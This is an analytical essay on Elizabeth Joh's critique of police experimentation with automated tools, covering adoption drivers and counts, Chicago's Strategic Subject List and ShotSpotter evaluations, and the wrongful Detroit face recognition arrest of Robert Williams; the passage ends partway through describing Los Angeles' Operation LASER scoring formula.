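# Elizabeth Joh's "Reckless Automation in Policing" and how fast police adopt new technology

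## How American police adopt automated tools, and why it happens fast

In *Reckless Automation in Policing* (2022), a short commentary in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Elizabeth Joh argues that American police departments try out automated tools on communities in disregard of the risks. These tools help police decide whom to stop and where to patrol. Joh is a law professor at the University of California, Davis. Her faculty profile lists articles on police technology going back to 2006 and a seat on the National Academies' committee on face recognition. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), a UCLA Law Review essay, she asked for rules on robots that can use force before such machines became common. Dallas police had just killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot.

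In November 2011 Time magazine named the predictive policing program in Santa Cruz, California, one of the year's 50 best inventions. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban the technology. *Police Technology Experiments* (Joh, 2025), a longer article that builds on the 2022 commentary, opens with this story. Joh notes that police sometimes abandon a tool because it doesn't work and sometimes because residents object. The ban alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecasts were any good.

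### The tools

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, or who is likely to commit it or become a victim. A face recognition search compares one face image with a database and returns possible matches, which don't establish the person's identity. License plate readers photograph passing vehicles and store their plate numbers and basic details in a database that police can search later.

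Gunshot detection systems use acoustic sensors on buildings and street lights. An algorithm filters the sounds, and an analyst at the vendor listens to the ones it flags and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for such a system in 2018. Police drones carry cameras over a scene. In "drone as first responder" programs, they wait on launchpads around the city and fly to emergency calls, often arriving before any officer. Software does more and more of the flying. AI report-writing tools draft an officer's incident report from body camera recordings and dispatch records, and the officer is supposed to check the draft.

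Joh uses the term "algorithmic surveillance tool" for software that sorts large amounts of data to tell police whom or where to investigate. Drones that officers fly by hand and programs that write incident reports do not fit that description, and Joh does not discuss drones in her 2022 commentary. Figures on drones and report writing are therefore relevant to how fast police adopt technology in general, but only indirectly to her complaint. The distinction is getting harder to make, though. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that the vendor Flock Safety turned its drones into flying plate readers in 2025, a step that requires very little extra software.

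### Why they spread quickly

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and in 2022 Joh wrote that this decentralized system "permits and encourages experimentation with new technologies". No national body has to approve a purchase, so a vendor that fails to persuade one police chief can try another department.

Decentralization can't be the whole explanation for fast adoption, because one could as easily expect thousands of small departments with small budgets and no engineers to adopt technology slowly. ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023), a report from a technology-policy think tank, treats adoption as still needing encouragement, and its recommendations include a federal grant challenge. In 2025 Joh gave four further causes.

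Joh begins with constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but it generally leaves unprotected what they show in public, such as their faces, and much of what they have given to companies, such as purchase records. Automated tools use both kinds of information. Los Angeles police, for instance, used a data platform from the company Palantir in Operation LASER, a program that ran from 2011 to 2019 and scored people for their risk of violence. The platform can link criminal histories with utility bills, retail purchases and records from debt collectors. The Supreme Court has set some limits. Police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest (*Riley*, 2014) and to obtain a phone's past locations from the phone company (*Carpenter*, 2018). It remains unsettled how much other digital information those rulings protect, and in the meantime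 police can collect a great deal without a judge's approval.

Money also drives rapid adoption. The 2008 recession cut local police budgets as "data-driven" policing was replacing community policing as reformers' favored model, and software appeared to offer a way to do more with less. One aerial surveillance company told police that its system cost less than one helicopter and covered 10,000 times the area. Federal grants also encouraged adoption. The Smart Policing Initiative funded the start of Operation LASER, and Joh cites James Byrne and Gary Marx, who in 2011 attributed the rapid pace of adoption largely to federal support.

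Federal grants for police technology also go to departments outside big cities. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, records that the Justice Department gave police in Visalia, California, a $153,000 matching grant for body cameras in 2017. AI report-writing tools now draw on body camera footage, so a grant for one tool can make it easier to adopt another. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh had predicted that federal money would bring robots to local departments as it had brought body cameras and data analysis.

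Joh's third cause is vendors. Most departments cannot build these systems, so they buy, license or subscribe to them. To win public contracts that may renew for years, companies offer free trials and heavy discounts and help departments apply for funds or get through public bidding rules. In New York, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) attributes the growth of police drone fleets partly to aggressive promotions, free trials and expanded offers from vendors that already hold contracts for other surveillance equipment. The state has also raised its funding every year. A free trial can let police use a tool before a city council has had to vote on its price. It also leaves the company to make many of the decisions about design and control that a police department might otherwise make.

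The last cause is the shortage of specific rules. When Joh wrote in January 2025, no comprehensive federal law governed police use of these technologies, or artificial intelligence more broadly, and state and local rules covered only some tools in some places. Police departments began using AI to write reports, for example, before most legislatures had considered the practice. In mid-2026, Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least two states, California and Utah, had recent laws on it.

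Joh does not rank or measure the four causes. Weak constitutional limits and missing statutes explain why departments are free to buy automated tools, and grants and salesmanship partly explain why they want to. Two news reports suggest other motives. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) points to chronic staffing shortages. In a survey by the trade site Police1, around 75% of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies.

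Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) also links adoption to worry about excessive force and officer safety after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, which raised demand for equipment that reduces direct encounters. Minnesota agencies spent more than $1 million on drones in 2023, 44% more than the year before. If Axios is right about the motive, criticism of the police is helping to drive adoption.

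### How many agencies use them

Nobody keeps a complete register of the automated tools police use, and the available counts measure different things, so it is risky to estimate growth by comparing an early count with a later one.

*Sheriffs’ Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) provides the most careful baseline, from a nationally representative survey by the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. In 2020, 3.9% of sheriffs' offices regularly used face recognition, 4.0% gunshot detection and 20.1% plate readers. The survey also found that 11.8% used data for predictive policing and 29.1% had cameras on drones.

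Those percentages make the tools look rarer than they were, because most sheriffs' offices are small. Offices with plate readers employed 60.7% of all deputies, and offices with face recognition employed 22.2%. About 90% of offices with 500 or more deputies had plate readers, compared with under 4% of those with 24 or fewer. Residents of large counties were therefore far more likely to live under these systems than the percentages of offices suggest.

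Brooks' figures leave out city police departments. The survey behind them excludes special-purpose agencies, federal agencies and sheriffs who only run jails and guard courts, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The bureau ran the next round of the survey in 2025.

The Atlas of Surveillance has a wider scope. Journalism students and volunteers working with EFF search news articles, council agendas and public records for evidence that an agency has a given technology. In November 2022, EFF announced that the Atlas had 10,000 data points on about 5,500 agencies, and took the growth as a sign that high-tech surveillance had reached even the smallest towns. By August 2026, it had more than 15,000 data points in over 6,000 jurisdictions.

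Changes in the researchers' records account for much of the movement in this total, which appears to have risen 50% in under four years. EFF reported more than 12,000 at the end of 2023. The total fell to about 11,700 in 2024 because EFF (2024) deleted its records of police partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, not because police gave up hundreds of systems. In the same year, one newspaper's data project let the team add more than 300 agencies with plate readers at once.

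The totals also mix face recognition with body cameras and voluntary camera registries. Many entries have no date. The full entry for Ventura, California, is that the department "has access to a face recognition system". The entry for Woodland, California, lists 2013 as the start of the city's predictive policing but gives no end date. The Atlas is therefore poor evidence of how fast adoption is growing, though it is good evidence that a particular town has a particular tool. It also undercounts, since its makers describe their findings as the tip of the iceberg.

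Even a legal mandate to report doesn't get answers from every police agency. Virginia requires an inventory of police surveillance equipment, and in 2024 the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services got answers from 275 of 335 agencies.

EFF (2025) obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran in the network of Flock Safety, a license plate reader vendor, between December 2024 and October 2025. If all of those agencies are among the 18,000 American police agencies, more than one in five was searching the network. The figure leaves out agencies that use only other companies' readers, and the search records don't show whether the searching agency owns any cameras. They also don't show which agencies have left the network. At least 30 cities ended or canceled plate reader contracts between early 2025 and February 2026, according to an NPR count that Stateline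 cites.

Evidence on face recognition is thinner. In a 2024 survey of Michigan agencies, reported by News From The States, 10% said they used it and 26% said they used plate readers. 3% reported using artificial intelligence or other predictive tools, though about a third of law enforcement leaders said their departments had adopted such technology or intended to. The survey covers one state and relies on agencies' own reports. Figures also depend on what counts as using face recognition. Several small departments around Los Angeles appear in the Atlas because they can search a county-run face database, but an agency that does so twice a year might well answer on a federal survey that it does not "regularly" use face recognition.

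Drones are the clearest example of police adoption suddenly speeding up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires a drone to stay within its pilot's sight, so a department that wants to send one across a city needs a waiver. EFF reports that the FAA granted 976 waivers between the launch of the first drone-as-first-responder program in 2018 and April 2025. The agency streamlined its process that April, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained waivers under the new procedure.

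This is also the nearest thing to a test of Joh's point about rules, because the numbers jumped after the regulator eased a federal rule that had been slowing departments down. But drones were getting cheaper and vendors were selling hard over the same period, so the rule change may not explain the whole increase. The waiver count includes fire and emergency services, and some police departments on the list have not launched a program. It leaves out ordinary drones that an officer flies within sight, which are now widespread. Axios found that almost every major metropolitan area has at least one law enforcement agency with drones, even where, as in Seattle, the biggest city's police have none.

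AI report writing has no baseline from around 2022, and Brooks' tables on the 2020 survey have no column for it. By mid-2026 the software company Mark43, which serves more than 300 public safety agencies, told Stateline that dozens of them were using, testing or evaluating its AI features. Honolulu's police had announced a pilot of a rival product from Axon the year before. In September 2026, News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (2026) described officers in New Jersey towns such as Mount Holly and Eastampton relying on AI to draft incident reports. Mark43's figure covers only one vendor and includes a second feature, which summarizes case files. It also counts routine users together with departments that are only trying the software, and Joh's argument is about trials of unproven tools.

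## What Joh argued in 2022

The 2022 commentary is about 14 pages long and grew out of a 2021 symposium, "Technology Law as a Vehicle for Anti-Racism". Joh asks readers to consider the people whom police automation harms before they consider the technology. Police often test new tools in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, sometimes without residents' knowledge. The tools' mistakes lead to stops and arrests. Joh adds that constant surveillance does psychological harm, and that the burden falls mostly on Black, brown and low-income people with little political power.

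Joh accepts that innovation in policing can be good, since crime changes and police have to change with it. But she objects that departments test new tools on people without any of the ethical checks medical researchers face.

### Repairing machines or protecting people

Most proposals for regulating automated decisions fall under what Joh calls algorithmic accountability, meaning reforms to the tool itself. A face recognition program that learned mostly from white faces will make more errors on other faces, so reformers ask for better training data. Designers can also build their own assumptions into a program, so some scholars want the public to be able to inspect code and data. Some call for a right to an explanation when even the programmers can't say why a system reached a result. Vendors' trade secrets have also made it hard for criminal defendants to see the source code of the DNA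 software that linked them to a crime.

Joh thinks these reforms are worthwhile but the wrong place to start. Repairs take time, and police keep acting on flawed results in the meantime. Even a perfect repair would leave some of the harm in place. Joh points out that poor communities live under more kinds of surveillance at once than other groups, and more accurate software would not change that.

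But the contrast between fixing machines and protecting people is somewhat exaggerated. Joh's accountability measures include calls to ban or pause face recognition, and local ordinances on surveillance technology, which 16 jurisdictions had passed by 2021. A ban protects people immediately without improving any software. Joh adds a set of questions for police to answer before a trial begins.

### The Belmont principles

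The questions come from the ethics of research on human subjects. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had offered 600 African American men treatment for "bad blood", along with meals, medical exams and burial insurance. The Service was actually studying the effects of untreated syphilis. Nobody told the men this, and the Service denied them access to a cure. That scandal and others led to a national commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) still shapes American research ethics.

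The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, so researchers need their informed consent. Beneficence means protecting subjects' well-being, so researchers must weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, so researchers must choose subjects fairly. The commission warned against repeatedly choosing racial minorities, the poor or people in institutions because they are easy to reach.

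Police departments usually consider none of this, according to Joh. They may pilot a tool without telling residents or asking their views, comparing its likely harms and benefits, or asking whether it burdens one community unduly. Police have made the comparison with medicine themselves. Los Angeles police called the time an officer spent in a predicted crime hotspot "dosage" and likened Operation LASER, their scheme for scoring people, to a doctor removing tumors.

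Joh doesn't treat police trials as literal medical experiments or propose that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, apply their technical rules to policing. The commentary leaves open how a whole neighborhood could consent. Joh's 2025 article goes further and sets out a review procedure.

Joh also notes that the federal rules on human subjects exclude criminal investigation, but her footnote cites the wrong paragraph, § 46.101(l)(4). The exclusion is at § 46.102(l)(3), in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). It covers information that a criminal justice agency collects or analyzes under legal authority "solely for criminal justice or criminal investigative purposes".

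An ordinary face recognition search in a theft case is plainly outside the research rules because it is done "solely" for a criminal investigation. Chicago's scoring program is a harder case, because it had money from the Justice Department's research arm, a university team built the model, and outside evaluators published their results in a journal. The rules define research as systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and under them some demonstration programs may include research. Joh's comparison may therefore be closer to literal in Chicago than she claims.

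### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 Chicago police began scoring people for their risk of shooting someone or getting shot within the next 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from data without names, and the police matched the results to individuals. The model went through six versions. The first five were called the Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", and the sixth was called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

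Version 1 used only records of whom a person had been arrested with. According to *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), the model counted how many of a person's fellow arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were one arrest further away. It gave more weight to recent links, and the estimated risk rose at an increasing rate as links accumulated. For some people it produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. The evaluators thought these figures reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the model's output was capped at "500+".

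Version 5 instead used how often a person had been a victim of a shooting or assault, age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime, and gang affiliation. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. That could include drivers arrested for certain kinds of speeding, but not gunshot victims with no arrest record. Joh, citing Chicago magazine, reports that most Black men aged 20 to 29 in the city had a score.

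Many of the 400,000 scores were presumably low, so that figure isn't the number of people police singled out. The list that went to district commanders in the 2013 pilot had 426 names.

The best-known use of the scores was the "custom notification", a home visit in which police warned a person and offered social services. Joh suspects that many visits amounted to little more than telling potential criminals to behave. A score was also one of ten possible criteria for selecting someone for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, arrest reports included the scores as well.

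Joh quotes the inspector general's office calling the scores "unreliable", which a footnote in the advisory defines as a poor basis for police operations, not statistical failure. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything that happened to a person in those years. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. Training was also poor. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified 16.3% as confirmed gang members. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received some.

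The most serious finding for Joh's argument is that arrests raised a person's score even if they never led to a conviction. Someone who received a notification might then face harsher charges after a later arrest. The inspectors concluded that the program may in effect have punished people for crimes they were never convicted of.

Joh cites a RAND blog post for the list's nickname but does not discuss RAND's evaluation, which is the best evidence on whether the program worked. Chicago police were unwilling to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on it with a statistically weighted group of similar former arrestees over the following year. The people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on the list. Homicides fell after the list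 was introduced, but they had begun falling months earlier.

One difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although the numbers are tiny, with nine arrests against five in the matched group. Police told the evaluators that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so it may have helped solve cases. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. Any assessment of the program should include that possible benefit, but the study counted arrests, not convictions, and detectives who start from a list will tend to arrest people on it whether or not they have the right person.

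The pilot was also barely a prevention program. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, so most told their officers to contact the people on the list, at home or when they came across them. Formal visits with a notification letter took place in only one of 22 districts. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a later presentation to a National Academies workshop, Hollywood said that the department never managed to fit the models into its operations. Hollywood also thought the public had feared the models more than necessary, because they mostly predicted who would become a victim. This does not quite answer the civil liberties complaint, since a victim forecast can still lead police to stop someone more often.

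### The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police seem to have done nothing to identify him for about five months, according to a Michigan Public (2020) report based on a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In March 2019 they arranged a face recognition search. A Michigan State Police examiner uploaded a still from the store's video, and the software compared it with a database of 49 million photos. The vendor had started out selling software for managing mugshots and added face recognition from subcontractors. Joh reports that the vendor did not measure the systems' accuracy or bias.

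The search returned Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, as a possible match. According to PBS, the search report had a warning in bold capitals at the top that the result was an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. In the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*, Williams's lawyers describe the search image as blurry and dark, with the face partly hidden and turned from the camera. The search matched it to the photo on Williams's expired driver's license.

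Detectives then put Williams's picture in a six-photo lineup, and a security consultant for the store picked it out. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the consultant had never seen the thief in person, already knew about the face recognition lead, and looked at a still from the video while choosing. If so, the lineup did little to check the software's result, because the consultant, like the program, was comparing a bad image with a photo of Williams. The complaint also alleges that the detective left all of this out of the warrant request.

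Police arrested Williams at home on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and daughter. They took his mugshot, fingerprints and a DNA sample and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he asked whether they thought all Black men looked alike. They eventually acknowledged that they had the wrong man, and Williams sued the following year.

The parties settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The city did not admit liability (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024), but it promised to enforce a new face recognition directive.

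The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main rules. Police may not arrest someone solely on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They may hold a lineup only if independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The second rule addresses the central problem, because a lookalike found by the software will tend to mislead a witness too.

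The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Police must tell the prosecutor if the only evidence was a search result, alone or with a lineup, according to the ACLU's summary (2024). The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028. Police can still use face recognition, and Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that Williams and the ACLU got some but not all of what they had hoped for.

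These rules regulate what detectives may do with a result, which was where the case most obviously went wrong. They don't fit either side of Joh's contrast very well, because they neither improve the software nor require consent or an ethical review before a trial.

### How well the word "reckless" fits

Joh uses "reckless" in the criminal law sense and cites the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in that situation, a condition Joh's footnote omits. Someone who should have noticed a risk but didn't is at most negligent. Joh's use of the word therefore implies that the police knew of the risks, but she says little about what they knew.

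In Chicago the answer depends on the year. The 2013 pilot used a short list, drew on published research about social networks and homicide, and had outside evaluators. It risked bringing police attention to people who had done nothing new, and commanders should have had better instructions. But apart from the lack of consent, a limited trial with an independent evaluation is close to meeting the standards of research ethics. The ACLU of Illinois said in 2020 that Chicago should never have used the models, citing years of criticism and a study that found them ineffective, but that study did not yet exist in 2013.

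The charge of recklessness is much stronger after August 2016, when RAND's evaluation appeared. The department replied that RAND had tested a very early version and that Version 5 was "significantly improved", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Neither the department nor RAND ever evaluated Version 5. Its scores stopped changing in August 2016, and police kept relying on them for almost two and a half years. They ended the program in November 2019, a month after the federal grant period ended.

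The risk by then was substantial, because a score could contribute to tougher prosecution. It was also hard to justify, since the only measured benefit was that the list may have helped solve a handful of shootings. It is less clear that officials consciously disregarded the risk. The model's developers had reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, so officials had some reason to think the predictions had improved. But RAND had also found that police had no real plan for acting on the predictions, a problem that better predictions would not fix. "Reckless" seems a fair description of what Chicago did from 2016 to 2019, but not of the original pilot.

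Joh treats two risks in the Detroit case as one. The first is that any match may be wrong. The search report given to the detectives included a warning about this, which is the best evidence of conscious disregard in either case. But it is stronger evidence against the people who handled the lead than against the decision to adopt the tool. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the department had no face recognition policy at the time and did not train officers in the dangers. Leaving officers without rules could be reckless if the department's leaders understood the danger, and negligent if they didn't.

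The second risk is that the software errs more often on Black faces. Joh asks whether Michigan police should have used a system "demonstrated to make racially disproportionate mistakes". But the federal study she cites, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, came out in December 2019, about nine months after the search. That was a few weeks before the arrest, but nobody could reasonably expect a detective with an open warrant to have read it.

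Joh also cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as showing that face recognition misidentified Black women up to a third of the time. That study came early enough, but it measured how often commercial software correctly labeled a face as male or female, which is a different task from finding one person among millions. The federal study is better evidence because it covered algorithms in the software Michigan used and found them significantly less accurate on African American and Asian faces than on white ones. Both studies are now years old, so neither is a reliable measure of the products police buy today.

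Joh also writes that American policing is "rife with" reckless automation. Two cases aren't enough to show that, especially when they became famous because they went badly.

### Joh's earlier view of technology and discretion

Jeffrey Vagle, a law professor at Georgia State University, cites the commentary in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), an essay arguing that AI tools can help police avoid accountability. He cites it for a point from Joh's background discussion, that automation can make police less accountable, and doesn't discuss the comparison with human experiments. Joh mentions the commentary in a footnote to her 2025 article, which Jotwell reviewed favorably.

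Vagle's footnote also contrasts the commentary with Joh's 2007 article, *Discretionless Policing*, which recommended technology to reduce officers' discretion. An officer who decides whom to stop can act on prejudice, and a machine that applies one rule to everybody leaves less room for it. On that view, automation protects the same people Joh sees as its victims in 2022.

The two positions may be easier to reconcile than the footnote suggests. The tools in Joh's 2022 cases gave police new reasons to suspect people without reducing their discretion. Chicago's commanders received a list of names and had wide freedom over what to do with it, and a Detroit detective chose to treat a lead as nearly enough for an arrest.

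## Joh's procedure for reviewing police trials, and doubts about it

The 2022 commentary gives police some questions to ask before they try a tool. Joh doesn't say who should check the answers, what steps the check should follow, or who could stop a trial that was going badly.

In *Ethical AI in American Policing* (2022), Joh criticized other people's proposals for similar vagueness. Governments, nonprofits and companies had published many sets of principles for responsible AI, but Joh thought they were of limited use to police. For example, an officer who knows that AI should be fair still may not know whether a street's history of computer alerts justifies frisking someone there. Joh wanted guidance written specifically for American policing.

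The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the same year, had this weakness. It warned that some new uses of AI on sensitive data might count as experiments on human subjects and need closer ethical review. It listed criminal justice as a sensitive area but, as Joh points out, did not explain what that meant for police.

### The 2025 procedure

In *Police Technology Experiments*, Joh defines an experiment as police using an unproven automated system to surveil people and intervene in their lives. So a department that adopts a tool to find out whether it works is experimenting, whatever it calls the program. Joh concedes that these are not strictly scientific experiments, since police don't assign people or places at random. But Chicago police described the Strategic Subject List as "experimental research" when they responded to the inspector general's criticisms.

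Before a trial, reviewers would decide whether the promised benefits justify testing on the public at all, given the possible harms. They would look for other ways to test the technology and take particular care where the trial would affect a vulnerable community. During the trial, the department would test a hypothesis that evidence could refute and follow a written protocol for using the tool and collecting data, and someone would oversee its work. A mandatory evaluation would then assess whether the results supported the hypothesis and whether unexpected harms counted against keeping the tool. Joh writes that "no experiment deemed a failure should be permitted to continue".

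Joh's procedure takes up about a page and a flowchart. Joh doesn't name a reviewer, set a threshold for failure or give anyone the power to cancel a contract. The procedure also has no consent step, despite Joh's complaint in 2022.

### Chicago's gunshot detection, stage by stage

Chicago's $33 million contract was with ShotSpotter, a company now called SoundThinking. The city had already tried the technology twice, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police cameras installed in 2003 included gunshot detection, which the city later judged ineffective and too expensive. From 2012, ShotSpotter sensors covered parts of four police districts. The 2018 contract extended coverage to 12 districts and made Chicago the company's largest customer. The city based the contract on one that Louisville, Kentucky,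 had signed, without inviting bids.

A reviewer in 2018 could have asked for results from the four districts before approving the other eight. Firing a gun under controlled conditions could also have tested whether the sensors detect gunfire, without sending police to anybody's street. VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, an evidence review for the conservative Manhattan Institute, cites tests of this kind with detection rates from 70% in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. Such tests can't show what officers will do when they arrive, so there was still a case for a live trial.

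The ethical review would have had to consider where the sensors went. Joh cites the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law group, which found the sensors in the 12 districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents. VerBruggen mapped sensors against shootings and found that their locations closely matched. Both findings can be true. The people who had to live with the extra police visits also stood to gain most if shootings fell, so the case for the trial depended heavily on how likely that was.

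Chicago never wrote down a hypothesis. Joh supplies one for it: sending police to automatically detected gunshots will reduce gun violence.

The city also didn't keep the records that a good protocol would have required. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts, and nobody recorded the outcome of one in six. Police documented evidence of a gun offense after 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. The Chicago Office of Inspector General could link only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a documented investigatory stop, in which an officer briefly detains someone on reasonable suspicion. Officers recovered guns in 152 of those cases. The true number of stops was probably higher, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned the system but had no matching alert number.

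The inspectors read 72 of these unmatched reports. In ten of them, officers had cited the area's past alerts to help justify a stop or a frisk, without responding to any particular alert. In one case, a man had made an obscene gesture at the officers, who then noticed a heavy object in his pocket. They cited the many alerts and gang activity nearby as reasons to think it might be a gun, but found no weapon. Ten reports are too few to establish how common this was. It is still a serious side effect, because an alert that nobody confirmed can make a person look more suspicious weeks later. A protocol could have forbidden officers to use alerts this way.

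Writing the protocol first would also have defined what counted as success. In another case, officers responding to an alert stopped a man and arrested him for possessing crack cocaine. Joh wouldn't count that arrest in the system's favor, since it is irrelevant to the hypothesis about gun violence.

### Did the system fail?

Joh concludes that the inspector general's data did not support the hypothesis. But the inspectors measured how often police found evidence, not how often people got shot, so their figures can't show whether she is right. A system that led police to evidence 9% of the time might still deter shooters. The inspectors also warned that the records might be too poor to show whether the system was worth having.

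A May 2022 draft of Joh's *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (2022) contains a related mistake. It presents the lack of any significant effect on gun homicides as a finding about Chicago, but the finding comes from a study of 68 large counties across the country, which the inspectors had summarized as background.

SoundThinking, the vendor, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, with a recording, a time and a location. Shooters pick up their shell casings and witnesses leave, so an officer who finds nothing has not shown that the alert was false. This is a fair point, but the company's claim that only 0.5% of alerts are false is much weaker. According to VerBruggen, the company's accuracy figures come from an analysis it commissioned, which relied on customers to report errors. An officer who finds an empty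 street usually can't tell whether the noise was a gun or a firework, and so has no error to report.

SoundThinking also says that during the 17 months the inspectors reviewed, its system alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. More recent city data suggest that the system contributes much less. VerBruggen found that in the first nine months of 2024, officers gave aid to a gunshot victim after 160 alerts, and in all but eight of those cases someone had also called 911.

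To test Joh's hypothesis, researchers have to compare the change in shootings where sensors were installed with the change over the same period in similar places without them. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) did this in *Staggered Deployment of Gunshot Detection Technology in Chicago, IL*, using the city's expansion of its sensor network between 2012 and 2018. They used synthetic controls, combinations of uncovered areas weighted to closely match the covered area's earlier gun violence. Any gap that opens between the two after the sensors arrive is an estimate of the effect. They found no effect on fatal or nonfatal shootings.

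Piza reports the same result for Kansas City in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*. In both cities, police recovered more guns in the covered areas but didn't solve a larger share of gun crimes. Joh's hypothesis therefore looks wrong for Chicago, based on much better evidence than the 9.1% figure.

A gunshot detector might also save lives by helping people survive after they are shot. In September 2024, weeks before the contract ran out, the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) announced an analysis of shooting victims' survival. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between covered and uncovered districts, where neighborhoods are likely to be similar. With ShotSpotter, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower, against an overall rate of 17%, according to a Chicago Tribune editorial that the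 Star Tribune reprinted as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024). The covered districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and 4% of that is about 85 lives a year.

The researchers gave this "a 3-in-4 chance", which leaves plenty of doubt. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the synthetic controls. Saving 85 lives a year in 12 districts would mean about seven fewer fatal shootings per district each year, but VerBruggen reports that the Chicago research put the effect between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more per district in total. The two analyses cover different years, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Crime Lab also wasn't fully independent, since it had helped set up the police centers that handled the alerts and had employed their first analysts.

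Still, the Crime Lab's question was a good one, and Chicago should have been asking it since 2018. If the city had decided at the start to measure victims' survival, it could have collected six years of data instead of arguing over a new estimate in the contract's last weeks.

A full evaluation would also measure the effect on other people who call the police. Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, found that roughly 70 alerts a day drew Chicago officers away from 911 emergencies. VerBruggen reports that officers were dispatched to the most urgent calls 22% more slowly in areas covered by ShotSpotter, and that the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

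The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that response times later fell by 2.36 minutes in the police beats that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes in beats that never had any. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* objected that the project's headline figure, a 4.2-minute improvement, compared different seasons and left out calls about gunshots. The smaller figures compare the same months in different years, so they avoid the seasonal problem, but they may still leave out calls about gunshots.

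### Ending the contract

Joh criticizes Chicago for renewing the contract in August 2021 despite the inspector general's findings. But the city had used its option to extend in December 2020, eight months before the findings came out. The June 2023 renewal, for more than $10 million under Mayor Brandon Johnson, is a better example. By then the city had known for almost two years that it couldn't demonstrate the system's value, and Johnson had promised to end the contract.

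The system shut down in September 2024, after the city had spent more than $53 million. Johnson was keeping a campaign promise, not responding to an evaluation, and the city council had voted only days earlier to extend the service. Under Joh's rule a failed trial must end, but in Chicago critics pointed to the 9.1% and supporters to the 85 lives, and they disagreed about what counted as failure. The rule would have needed an agreed measure of failure and a person or body with the authority to apply it.

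### How officers could raise a score in Los Angeles

Operation LASER shows why reviewers need to read the protocol as well as the results. Los Angeles police gave people points to identify "Chronic Offenders". In the original version, a person got five points for each of four factors: gang membership, being on parole or probation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They got one more point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. In other words:

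score = 5 × (number of factors that apply) + (number of contacts in two years)

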